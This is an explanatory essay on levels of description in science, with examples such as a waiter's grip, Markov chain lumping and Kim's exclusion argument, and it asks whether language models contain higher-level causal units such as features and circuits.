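# Levels of description in science, and whether language models contain higher-level causal units

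## What a level of description is, and what a language model is made of

A level of description is a set of variables, and the regularities among them, that people use to describe a system at a chosen degree of detail. One system can have several levels. For example, a scientist can accurately describe a brain as a vast number of particles, a lump of tissue with a weight and a temperature, a network of nerve cells, or a system that guides a hand to a cup. For most systems that science studies, researchers have a fair idea which levels are worth using. For large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, engineers know the lowest level exactly and anyone can observe the highest, but researchers disagree about whether anything stable lies between them.

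The psychologist David Rosenbaum saw a waiter in a restaurant pick up an upside-down cup with the thumb pointing at the table, turn it over and fill it. This led to a line of experiments on how people plan a grip, which Rounis, Zhang and colleagues (2017) review in *Factors influencing planning of a familiar grasp to an object*.

In quantum terms, the waiter, the cup and the table are all fields that obey one set of equations. The physicist Frank Wilczek, in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), calls these equations the Core Theory, an enlarged version of the Standard Model of particle physics. Physicists have tested them far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology requires, so nobody expects a waiter's arm to violate them. The Core Theory can explain why the cup is hard and why the fingers stop at its surface, but in practice it is no use for predicting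 where the thumb will go. The calculation is far too big, and its result would be a list of field values that didn't show which ones make up a thumb or a drink.

Classical physics treats the cup as a rigid body. The cup that Rounis and colleagues used was 118 millimetres tall and weighed 270 grams. An object's weight and surface explain how hard people grip it. *Efficiency in Rule- vs. Plan-Based Movements Is Modulated by Action-Mode* gives the example of an iron bar, which people grip tightly from the start because they know iron is heavy, and more tightly still if the bar is smooth. There is a physical reason, beyond convenience, to leave out quantum effects in the waiter's brain, which is that they end too soon to steer a nerve cell. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated that such effects last between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds before contact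 with their surroundings destroys them. The brain processes that matter for thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so even the fastest of them takes ten billion times longer than the longest-lived quantum effect.

The neural account addresses different questions, such as why a person can lose the skill of handling a cup after a stroke. The cup's weight and texture don't change, so its mechanics can't explain the loss. *Factors Influencing Manipulation of a Familiar Object in Patients With Limb Apraxia* describes an experiment in which stroke patients with limb apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, were asked to lift the same kind of cup or turn it over.

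The waiter starts with the thumb in an awkward position in order to finish with a comfortable grip, ready to pour. *Anticipation (second-order motor planning) is stored in memory* distinguishes this kind of planning, which depends on what the person means to do next, from planning that depends only on the object's properties, such as its size and position. Rounis and colleagues had thirty people lift or turn a cup on command, with a green line to show them where to grip. People began to move 13 milliseconds sooner, on average, when the action would end with the thumb up. The effect is small but regular, and its variables are a goal and a posture. Someone who knows that the waiter wants to fill the cup can guess the grip without knowing anything about that waiter's nerve cells.

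These four accounts can all be true at once. They would conflict if, say, the mechanics implied that the cup slips and the waiter's plan implied that it gets filled. The vision scientist David Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), made the same point about gas in a bottle. Physicists describe temperature and pressure at their own level, without an equation for every particle, and then try to show that the microscopic and macroscopic descriptions are consistent.

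### Coarse-graining and supervenience

The philosopher Christian List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, offers a way to make this exact. Start with the set X of all the states a system could be in, described as finely as possible. A higher level sorts those states into groups and ignores the differences within a group. Written as a function, this is

*f* : X → Z,

where Z is the set of higher-level states and *f* usually sends many members of X to one member of Z. Such a map is a coarse-graining. For a cup of tea, *x* might list the position and velocity of every molecule and *f*(*x*) might be the temperature. One level is higher than another if its grouping is strictly coarser. An awkward consequence, which List stresses, is that levels need not form a single stack. Biology and geology both sit above physics, and neither sits above the other.

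If *f* is a function, then two systems in the same lower-level state must be in the same higher-level state. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those supervene on the molecules. But it can have a different price, and it has a different painter, because price and authorship depend on things outside the canvas. The waiter's thumb is like the colours, but being a waiter is like the price, because it requires an employer. Similarly, which word a language model ranks highest supervenes on the numbers inside the model, but whether the resulting sentence is true generally does not.

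Supervenience is a weak condition, though. Whether the tea contains an even or an odd number of molecules supervenes on the state of the tea just as much as its temperature does. But the even-or-odd variable flips with every molecule that evaporates, and knowing it now doesn't help predict anything, including its own value a second later. Temperature, by contrast, has closure, which means that higher-level variables like it are nearly sufficient to predict their own future. So showing that a proposed higher level of a language model is a function of the activations establishes very little.

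### Size, parts and Marr's three levels

People use the word "level" for at least three different things, and arguments about language models often slide from one to another.

The simplest levels are levels of size. Cells, for example, are bigger than molecules. But size alone doesn't determine a thing's level, since a slab of marble is not at a higher level than the smaller pieces of marble in it. List takes the marble example from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim.

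Levels of organisation are levels of parts and wholes. The traditional picture is a layer cake, with particles at the bottom, then atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies, each layer built from the one beneath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists problems with this picture. Blood, for example, counts as a tissue, yet some of its ingredients, such as water and vitamins, are molecules rather than cells. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, still define levels by parts and wholes but reject the layer cake. On their account, a thing is at a lower level than a mechanism only if it is a working part of that mechanism, and it makes no sense to ask whether horses are at a higher level than hippocampi (parts of the brain) in general. They add that some mechanisms have no intermediate levels. A regular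 network of simple nodes may have nothing worth naming between the single node and the behaviour of the whole.

Marr's levels are three kinds of question about one machine that processes information. His example is a cash register.

- The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, because addition is the operation that fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and a returned item cancels out.
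- The level of representation and algorithm covers how. The register might use decimal numerals, start with the rightmost digits and carry.
- The level of hardware covers what physically does the work. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors.

Povich and Craver point out that these three levels are ways of describing the same whole, so none of them is a part of another. The number of levels isn't fixed, since Marr (1976) had listed four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) warn researchers who study neural networks to keep the three senses of "level" apart, and complain that such researchers often pick a level because earlier studies did.

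### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they process text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training.

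From there each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and every layer reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector *h* at a given position:

*h* ← *h* + attention(*h* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*h* ← *h* + feedforward(*h*)

Attention moves information between positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out representing both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, puts each result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second table to get the vector that it adds back. Each number that comes out of the non-linear function is the output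 of one neuron, as the term is used for these models.

After the last layer, one more multiplication gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, producing all of the model's output one token at a time.

The entries of those tables are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they differ from one input to the next.

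### A ladder of levels for language models

We can describe a language model at different levels, much as we did the waiter. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

| Level | What the description contains | A question that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on a chip | Additions and multiplications of numbers with limited precision | Why do two machines give slightly different probabilities? |
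| Weights and activations | Every number in the model, for this input | What exactly are the probabilities of "are" and "is"? |
| Features and circuits | Proposed units such as "the subject is plural", and the connections between them | Where does the model hold the fact that "keys" is plural, and what uses it? |
| Algorithms | Steps: find the subject, get its number, match the verb | Will a singular noun in between cause mistakes? |
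| Concepts and character | What the model treats the text as being about; traits such as caution or flattery | Why does it correct one user's grammar and praise another's? |
| Behaviour | Outputs over many inputs | How often does it get the verb right? |

The steps in the fourth row come from *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which uses verb agreement to show how claims at Marr's three levels differ. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim, the sequence of steps is an algorithmic claim, and "these neurons encode the subject's number" is an implementation claim. All three could be true together, and He and colleagues want researchers to state which kind of claim each study makes.

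"Ladder" is a slightly loose term for these levels, because they aren't in order of size. A feature, if features exist, is usually a direction in the space of activations that involves many neurons at once, so it isn't a bigger part built out of smaller ones. Some levels may also sit side by side, as biology and geology do.

Knowing a language model's hardware, software and training objective leaves its weights unexplained, though a quick reading of Marr might suggest that nothing is left to find out. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people understand the hardware very well, that the software specifies the matrix multiplications, and that engineers chose the training objective. But those multiplications are the same for every model of the same design, and with random weights they run just as smoothly and produce gibberish. Whatever makes one model good at verb agreement is in the particular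 weights that training produced, which no one wrote.

Language models are strange to study because they resemble computer programs in some ways and brains in others. An engineer can read any number in the model exactly, change it, and run the model again on the same input, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Computer programs are just as open to inspection, but programmers create their middle levels and often label them. If a language model has middle levels, they came from training and, like a brain's, had no designer.

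Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, argue that having access to every weight and activation is not the same as understanding a model, just as a list of molecular positions is not thermodynamics. They propose a coarse-graining in the sense above, a map learned from data that takes a model's activations to a summary of 128 numbers. They also compare models to software, which people understand through its data structures rather than through transistors. The software comparison seems weaker than the thermodynamic one, because somebody designed the data structures. The thermodynamic comparison is also imperfect, since averages work for a gas because its molecules are more or less interchangeable, and the weights of a trained model are not.

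Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, retold by Povich and Craver, is an old argument for expecting middle levels anyway. One watchmaker builds each watch in a single go and has to start over after every interruption, while the other first makes small stable assemblies and loses only the one in progress. Simon concluded that evolved systems will tend to consist of fairly independent parts, which are themselves made of such parts. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, since training adjusts all of a model's weights together and has no obvious counterpart to the interruptions.

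Researchers disagree about what the middle units would be. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats features as the fundamental units of representation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) starts from neurons and attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention step). *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) counts the move from neurons to features as an obstacle to explanation, partly because the simplified models researchers build from features leave much unexplained.

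Intermediate levels of description, such as features and personas, may name something in the model or may only be a way of talking about it. Kim suspected that talk of levels in general might be "a harmless but suggestive metaphor". List argues instead that it would be a kind of miracle if descriptions at many levels worked so well in science and nothing in reality corresponded to them. That is a decent argument for cells and temperature, which have a long record of success. Features and personas have a short record, so there is less reason so far to trust that they are causal units, meaning higher-level variables that count as causes.

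Some sceptics object that so many higher-level descriptions fit a network that no single one can count as the description of what it does. Others object that a description has to be nearly as long as the full list of weights to fit.

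## When descriptions at two levels agree

Suppose a cup of tea is cooling. A physicist with unlimited computing power could track every molecule in the tea and the room for a minute, then work out the tea's temperature. A cook could measure the temperatures of the tea and the room now and use a law of cooling to predict the tea's temperature a minute later. The two descriptions agree if the physicist and the cook always get the same answer.

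In symbols, let *x* be the exact state of the system and *f*(*x*) its coarse-grained state. Let *T* be the lower-level law, which takes each exact state to the next one, and let *g* be the higher-level law, which does the same for coarse-grained states. The descriptions agree if

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)) for every state *x*.

```
  f(x) ─────── g ──────▶ next coarse-grained state
   ▲                          ▲
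   f                          f
   │                          │
   x ───────── T ──────▶ next exact state
```

Mathematicians say that this diagram commutes, because both routes from the bottom left to the top right end in the same place. Butterfield (2011), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, says that the two levels "mesh". They fail to mesh if two exact states have the same coarse-grained state now but different ones a moment later. Then no law *g* can exist, because it would have to map one coarse-grained state to two different later ones. The higher level will look random even if the lower level is deterministic.

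### A three-state example

A Markov chain is a system that jumps between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here is one with three states.

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose an observer can't tell A from B and records both as M. The chance of going to C is 0.2 from either, so the observer can write down a law without knowing whether the system is in A or B. The system stays in M with probability 0.8 and goes to C with probability 0.2. From C, it goes to M with probability 0.6 and stays in C with probability 0.4.

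We can check that the diagram commutes by starting in A and taking two steps with the full table. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24, so the probability of M is 0.76. The merged law gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, which is also 0.76. Starting in B gives a different split between A and B (0.18 and 0.58) but the same total.

The general rule is a theorem of Kemeny and Snell, which Chakraborty (2026) sets out in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*. Merging states into groups gives a new Markov chain, whatever the starting probabilities, if and only if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. They can differ in every other way, and A and B, for example, have quite different probabilities of staying put.

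If B's row is changed to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the chance of going to C is 0.2 from A but 0.4 from B, so no single probability is right for M. When the system has just arrived from C, it is equally likely to be in A or B, and the chance that it goes back to C is 0.30. If it has stayed in M for one more step, B is more likely than A, and the chance is 0.314. With longer stays, the chance approaches 0.327. The present merged state is no longer enough to predict the next one. The system's history also helps, but knowing whether it is in A or B would help much more.

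The altered chain still has an exact higher level. A and C both go to B with probability 0.3, so an observer who cannot tell A from C can still write an exact law. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) makes the general point that some groupings of a chain can work while others fail. In the original chain, merging A with B and merging A with C both work, and neither grouping is coarser than the other. This is a small example of List's point that levels need not form a single stack.

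The round numbers in these examples make exact agreement look easier than it is. For any given grouping, *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) calls the chains that merge exactly a null set, which means that probabilities picked at random would have zero chance of producing exact agreement.

When a grouping works, there is usually a reason, and it is often symmetry. Chakraborty's example is a model with two urns and *N* labelled balls. At each step, someone picks a ball at random and moves it to the other urn. If *k* balls are in the left urn, that number falls by one with probability *k*/*N* and otherwise rises by one, whichever balls they are. With 100 balls in equilibrium, it takes 100 bits to specify where every ball is but only about 4.4 bits to specify the count. The other 95 or so bits don't help predict future counts.

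Butterfield considers two ways to repair a bad grouping. One is to split each group according to where its members go next, but the members of a new, smaller group may then go to different new groups, so the splitting has to be repeated. The other is to join groups until all the members of each group go to the same group next, which tends to produce groups too large to be informative. In the altered chain, splitting M gives back A and B, and joining M to C leaves a single state that is always followed by itself.

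### How much the lower level adds

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define closure in a way that also suggests how to measure departures from it. Write *X* for the lower-level process and *Z* for the higher-level one. *Z* has informational closure if

*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*),

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing gives about another. The right-hand side can never be smaller than the left, and the gap between them is what an observer loses by ignoring the lower level.

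For the original chain with A and B merged, the gap is zero. For the altered chain, the exact state gives about 0.027 bits of information about whether C comes next and the merged state gives about 0.005, so the merged description misses about four-fifths of what is predictable. Yet an observer who always used the long-run average of 0.314 for the chance of going from M to C would be quite well calibrated. No one who sees only the merged states could improve on that number by more than about 0.015. Whether a level is "nearly closed" can therefore depend on how one measures the error.

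Rosas and colleagues also prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure, which means that every distinction that affects the higher level's future is available at the higher level. Their example is a computer running the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, not on the details of the electrons in the transistors. They caution that if *X* leaves out part of the system, their test only identifies good predictors and doesn't guarantee what an intervention would do.

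A variable can also be closed trivially. One that never changes is closed because its past predicts its future perfectly. Pure noise is closed too if each value is independent of everything before it, because no lower-level detail then helps to predict it. To screen out such cases, Rosas and colleagues look at the smallest model that predicts a level as well as possible from its own past. For pure noise this model has only one state, so nothing is being computed at that level.

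A level can also be closed and informative but wrong for the question. For example, the weight of the waiter's cup is very stable, but it doesn't help predict where the thumb will go.

### From quantum mechanics to Newton's laws

Physicists describe a cup at the quantum level with a wave function, which gives probabilities for where the cup might be and how it might be moving. Classical physics uses just a position and a momentum. The obvious coarse-graining takes a wave function to its average position ⟨*x*⟩ and average momentum ⟨*p*⟩. Ehrenfest's theorem describes how these averages change, for an object of mass *m*:

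d⟨*x*⟩/d*t* = ⟨*p*⟩/*m*

d⟨*p*⟩/d*t* = ⟨*F*(*x*)⟩

This looks like Newton's second law, but there is a catch. Newton's law needs *F*(⟨*x*⟩), the force at the average position, and the theorem has ⟨*F*(*x*)⟩, the average of the force over all the positions where the object might be. The two are equal if the force is constant or varies linearly with position, as it does for an ideal spring. If the force depends on the square of the position, they differ, because ⟨*x*²⟩ is larger than ⟨*x*⟩² by the variance *σ*². More generally, for a smooth force and a narrow wave function,

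⟨*F*(*x*)⟩ ≈ *F*(⟨*x*⟩) + ½ *F*″(⟨*x*⟩) *σ*².

So Newton's law is a good approximation as long as the wave function is narrow compared with the distance over which the force curves.

However, wave functions spread, and *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) says that how fast they do so depends on the object's mass, chaos in its motion, and its interaction with its surroundings. By the standard formula for an object with no forces on it, a 270-gram cup whose position is uncertain by the width of an atom would take nearly three million years to double that uncertainty. An electron with the same initial uncertainty would take less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds because its mass is so much smaller.

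Ehrenfest's theorem also doesn't rule out a cup in a quantum superposition of two places. The average position would then be halfway between them, where there is no cup. Air molecules and light scatter off the cup differently depending on where it is, so the surroundings quickly record its position, and interference between "here" and "there" becomes practically impossible to detect. This process is called decoherence. *Decoherence without decoherence* (2009) explains that, in general, some states stay roughly intact through such interactions, while superpositions of them turn into mixtures. Physicists call the states that stay intact pointer states.

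Which states survive depends on how the system interacts with its surroundings. Rosaler (2015), in *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory*, cites calculations for an oscillator whose surroundings act on it through its position. The states that became entangled with the surroundings most slowly were narrow wave packets, with both position and momentum about as definite as quantum mechanics allows. This gives a physical reason to describe cups by position and momentum. Decoherence doesn't explain why people see only one outcome, so Rosaler adds a separate rule, whose details can vary with the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

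Classical physics is only approximately right, so the diagram can commute only approximately. Rosaler's version starts with a set of initial states for which the classical model matches the real object to within a margin of error *δ* for a length of time *τ*. For those states, the two routes around the diagram must stay within 2*δ* of each other until *τ*, with probability close to one. The bound is 2*δ* because the two models may each be off by *δ* in opposite directions.

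Outside that domain, the two theories can disagree by any amount. *"Formal" vs. "Empirical" Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction* (2015) uses this to answer a well-known objection from some philosophers and physicists, who deny that classical mechanics reduces to quantum mechanics because certain quantum formulas have no well-defined limit as Planck's constant goes to zero. Planck's constant is not zero in any real system, so the reduction depends instead on whether quantum mechanics can describe every real object that classical mechanics describes well, at least as accurately. Finding out which objects those are takes experiments as well as mathematics. Some of them are small. Rosaler points out that physicists use classical equations to guide particles in accelerators.

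### Gases and brains

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but as with the balls in the urns, it makes no difference which molecule is which. Temperature and pressure can therefore form a higher level of their own.

Butterfield counts the equations for diffusion and fluid flow as cases where the levels mesh, but only if we allow for a small class of unusual microscopic states and for agreement that may not last forever. The urns show why. If all 100 balls start on the left, the average surplus over an even split shrinks by 2% with each move. After 100 moves, an average of about 57 balls remain there. All 100 will eventually be back on the left, but the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰ moves, or about 10³⁰. For a gas, the corresponding wait is too long to matter in practice. A more practical limit is that air has no single temperature or pressure while it is bursting out of a punctured tyre.

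Descriptions of neurons correspond much less neatly to descriptions of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Someone sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Almost anyone can predict from what the person saw, knows and intends that the next digit will be 1. A neural description would be far more detailed but wouldn't show what this caller has in common with another whose neurons and muscles do something different.

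But the prediction can fail for reasons that don't show up in the caller's intentions, such as a faint or a tremor. The stroke patients with apraxia are a clearer case, because they may understand what they are meant to do with the cup and still be unable to do it properly. So closure at the level of goals is approximate, and holds best for healthy people in familiar situations. Rosas and colleagues found closed higher levels in some models of memory from computational neuroscience, though a model network is much simpler than a brain.

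### The dispute over reduction

If a higher level agrees with a lower one, is the higher-level theory just a consequence of the lower-level theory? The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of what this would take. One theory reduces to another if its laws follow from the other's laws plus "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies. For a simple gas, mechanics implies that the pressure *p* and volume *V* satisfy

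*pV* = ⅔ *N* × (average kinetic energy of a molecule),

where *N* is the number of molecules. The bridge law is that this average energy equals 3/2 *kT*, where *T* is now the temperature and *k* is a constant. Substituting gives *pV* = *NkT*, the familiar gas law. Nagel also allowed for cases where the higher-level law is only close to what follows from the lower-level theory.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that the special sciences, meaning all the sciences other than basic physics, mostly don't reduce in this way. He accepted that every event they deal with is a physical event. But the same higher-level kind can take many physical forms, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Money, for example, can be coins, paper, shells or entries in a bank's computer. A bridge law for money would need a long list of physical kinds joined by "or", and Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a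 list would appear in any law of physics. Hilary Putnam had already used multiple realisability to argue that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, given how different the brains of mammals and octopuses are.

Temperature is a problem for this argument because it is also multiply realisable, yet it is the textbook example of a successful reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that temperature amounts to different things in a gas, a solid and a plasma, and that even a vacuum can have a temperature. Jaegwon Kim concluded that reductions are usually local, so there might be one for pain in humans and another for pain in octopuses. Elliott Sober makes a different objection in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, and Butterfield agrees with him that a derivation full of "or"s is still a derivation and can still explain why the higher-level law holds.

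Kim also used multiple realisability against Fodor in a 1992 article. His example was jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and they all happen to be jadeite, we learn little about nephrite. So jade as such is a poor subject for scientific laws. Kim argued that if pain is as physically varied as Fodor believed, there may be no laws about pain in general either, and psychology would break up into separate sciences for different kinds of creature.

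The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* quotes Fodor as still "strongly inclined" in 1997 to think that multiple realisability refutes the reduction of psychology. But it argues that there is much less evidence for multiple realisability than he assumed, since neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying macaques.

The three-state chain illustrates the disagreement between Kim and Fodor. A and B are two realisers of M. In the original chain they behave differently but have the same chance of leading to C, so there is an exact law about M, as Fodor would hope. In the altered chain their chances differ, and Kim's worry is justified. Variety among the realisers rules out an exact law only if the differences affect what happens next at the higher level, so we have to check whether they do.

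Most groupings fail, so it would help to know why any particular one should succeed. Butterfield reports David Papineau's criticism that Fodor simply assumed the levels would mesh. Papineau suggests that in many cases selection makes them mesh. For example, shells and banknotes have similar economic effects because people stop accepting anything that doesn't work as money. Training a language model is also a kind of selection, but it selects weights for the outputs they produce. This gives us reason to expect regularities in the model's behaviour, but much less reason to expect a closed level between the behaviour and the weights.

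## When a higher-level variable counts as a cause

A barometer predicts storms fairly well, but holding its needle still wouldn't prevent one. A higher-level variable can likewise satisfy closure without being a cause. The waiter's intention to pour a drink might predict his grip without helping to cause it, if activity in his neurons produced both. Jaegwon Kim argued that intentions cannot cause movements unless they are identical with something physical.

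### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's argument depends on four claims that each look plausible but together seem contradictory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets them out.

- Mental causation: some events have mental causes. The waiter's thumb points at the table because he wants to pour a drink.
- Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The thumb moves because muscle fibres contract, the fibres contract because motor neurons release neurotransmitters, and so on.
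- Irreducibility: mental causes are distinct from physical causes. The usual reason for believing this is multiple realisability.
- Exclusion: an event can't have more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination. An example of overdetermination is a house that burns down because lightning strikes it just as a lit match falls into the rubbish.

If the neural activity is sufficient for the movement and the intention is distinct from that activity, exclusion implies that the intention doesn't cause the movement. This isn't a case of overdetermination like the match and the lightning, which are independent, because the intention supervenes on the neural activity. The intention also can't be an earlier link in the chain, since it occurs at the same time as that activity. It can't be a partial cause either under Kim's stronger version of exclusion, which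 says that an event with a sufficient cause has no other causes, even partial ones.

Philosophers disagree about which claim to reject. Epiphenomenalists deny that the mind causes anything, some dualists deny completeness, and reductionists such as Kim deny irreducibility. The fourth option is to deny exclusion.

The argument may also apply outside psychology, to biology, geology and economics. It certainly seems to apply to language models, where completeness is hardly in doubt because the weights and the activations at one layer determine the activations at the next. Anyone with a copy of the model can check this. So if exclusion is true, "the model wrote 'are' because it registered a plural subject" is at best a loose way of referring to some of these numbers.

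### What an intervention can show

James Woodward's theory of causation, interventionism, gives a reason to deny exclusion. As Millière and Buckner state it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probability of *Y*, with all the other variables held fixed. An intervention sets *X* from outside, overriding its usual causes. The barometer fails this test, because moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Millière and Buckner give another example of information without causation. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, an observer with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but that isn't evidence that the pond represents the word.

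Under this definition, an event can have more than one cause at a time. If someone tells the waiter that the cup is going in the dishwasher, and he then picks it up differently, his intention made a difference, and so did his neurons. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) similarly hold that an explanation that cites an algorithm should include what would have happened if a step in the algorithm had gone differently.

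The requirement to hold all other variables fixed creates a difficulty, because nobody can change the waiter's intention while keeping all his neurons in the same state. Interventionists usually reply that the requirement should cover only variables that can vary separately from *X*, which excludes whatever *X* supervenes on. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, doubts that this settles the matter, because every intervention on the higher level is also an intervention on the lower level. This makes it hard to show that the higher-level change produced the effect. Dewhurst concludes that interventionism supports higher-level causal explanations but not new causal powers.

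That seems right, but it makes little difference for language models. A researcher looking for a "plural subject" feature wants to know whether, and in what circumstances, changing the feature would change the verb, and doesn't expect the feature to override the arithmetic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* recounts an older exchange about which properties of a cause matter. Gus decides to turn on the light and flips a switch. If his decision had had the same physical properties but had somehow not been a decision to turn on the light, he would still have flipped the switch, so the mental property seems irrelevant. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer replied that this test also works in reverse. If Gus had made the same decision with different physical properties, he would still have flipped the switch, yet hardly anyone concludes that the physical properties were irrelevant.

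Louise Antony objected that the two cases are not symmetrical if, as Donald Davidson held, no strict laws govern the mental. Without such laws, she argued, we cannot say what the decision would have caused if its physical properties had been different. This makes the dispute partly factual, because in a system whose higher level is closed, a law determines what would have happened.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

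Stephen Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and no others. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, and being scarlet is not the same as being red. The exclusion principle therefore implies that the target's being red was irrelevant, which is absurd.

Yablo explains the problem in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* using the idea of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Being red screens off being scarlet, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. But being coloured does not screen off being red, because she would have ignored a green target. Yablo calls a cause proportional if it contains enough to produce the effect and nothing superfluous.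 Being scarlet includes more than Sophie's peck required, and being coloured does not include enough.

The waiter's intention may relate to the exact state of his neurons as red relates to scarlet. If he had intended to pour but his neurons had been in a slightly different state, his thumb would probably still have pointed at the table.

Christian List and the philosopher Peter Menzies turned this into a direct reply to Kim. Suppose a cause must make a difference, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it. If the target hadn't been scarlet, it might well have been some other red, and Sophie would still have pecked. So the target's being red made a difference, but its being scarlet did not. On this view, a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one. Whether it does depends on whether the effect is sensitive to how the higher-level state is realised, which varies from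 case to case.

Proportionality is too strong, though, as a strict condition on causes. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober consider a quantity *Y* that depends on *X* and equals 6 when *X* is either 3 or 22. If *X* was in fact 3, it seems true that *X* = 3 caused *Y* = 6, even though *X* = 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward agrees, and his alternative, given in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), treats proportionality as a matter of degree. He distinguishes causal claims that are false from those that are only less informative. "She pecked because it was coloured" is false, because it implies that she would peck at green. "She pecked because it was scarlet" is less informative, but not false, because it omits that she would peck at other reds.

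Yablo also warns against the much stronger demand that a cause screen off every rival and that no rival screen it off, which he calls superproportionality. This demand could leave an event with no cause at all. If each candidate has a 50% chance of screening off any other, he estimates that the chance that no candidate would qualify is 56% with two candidates and 94% with four. The 50% figure is a rough assumption, but a language model has vastly more than four candidates for the cause of any word.

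### The trouble with total cholesterol

Sophie's case is easy because every shade of red has the same effect on her. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, describes a case where the realisers of a higher-level state have different effects. In this imagined case, total cholesterol consists of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each can be low or high, and the total is medium if exactly one is high. The last two columns of this table give the risk of heart disease in two versions of the example.

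| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk, version 1 | Risk, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, when a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk of heart disease depends on the treatment. It is 0.1 if the treatment raises HDL and lowers LDL, and 0.8 if it does the reverse. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. Observational data wouldn't reveal the ambiguity. Under their assumptions about how common each kind of cholesterol is, 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, but that number doesn't describe the effect of either treatment. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity either, because it would measure only the effect of the drug the researchers used. Another drug with the same effect on the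 total could have the opposite effect on the heart.

In version 2, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 however the doctor produces a medium total, so the total counts as a cause of heart disease. In the same example, HDL also causes another disease, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium has no definite effect on that disease, because HDL could be either high or low. So whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on the effect as well as the variable.

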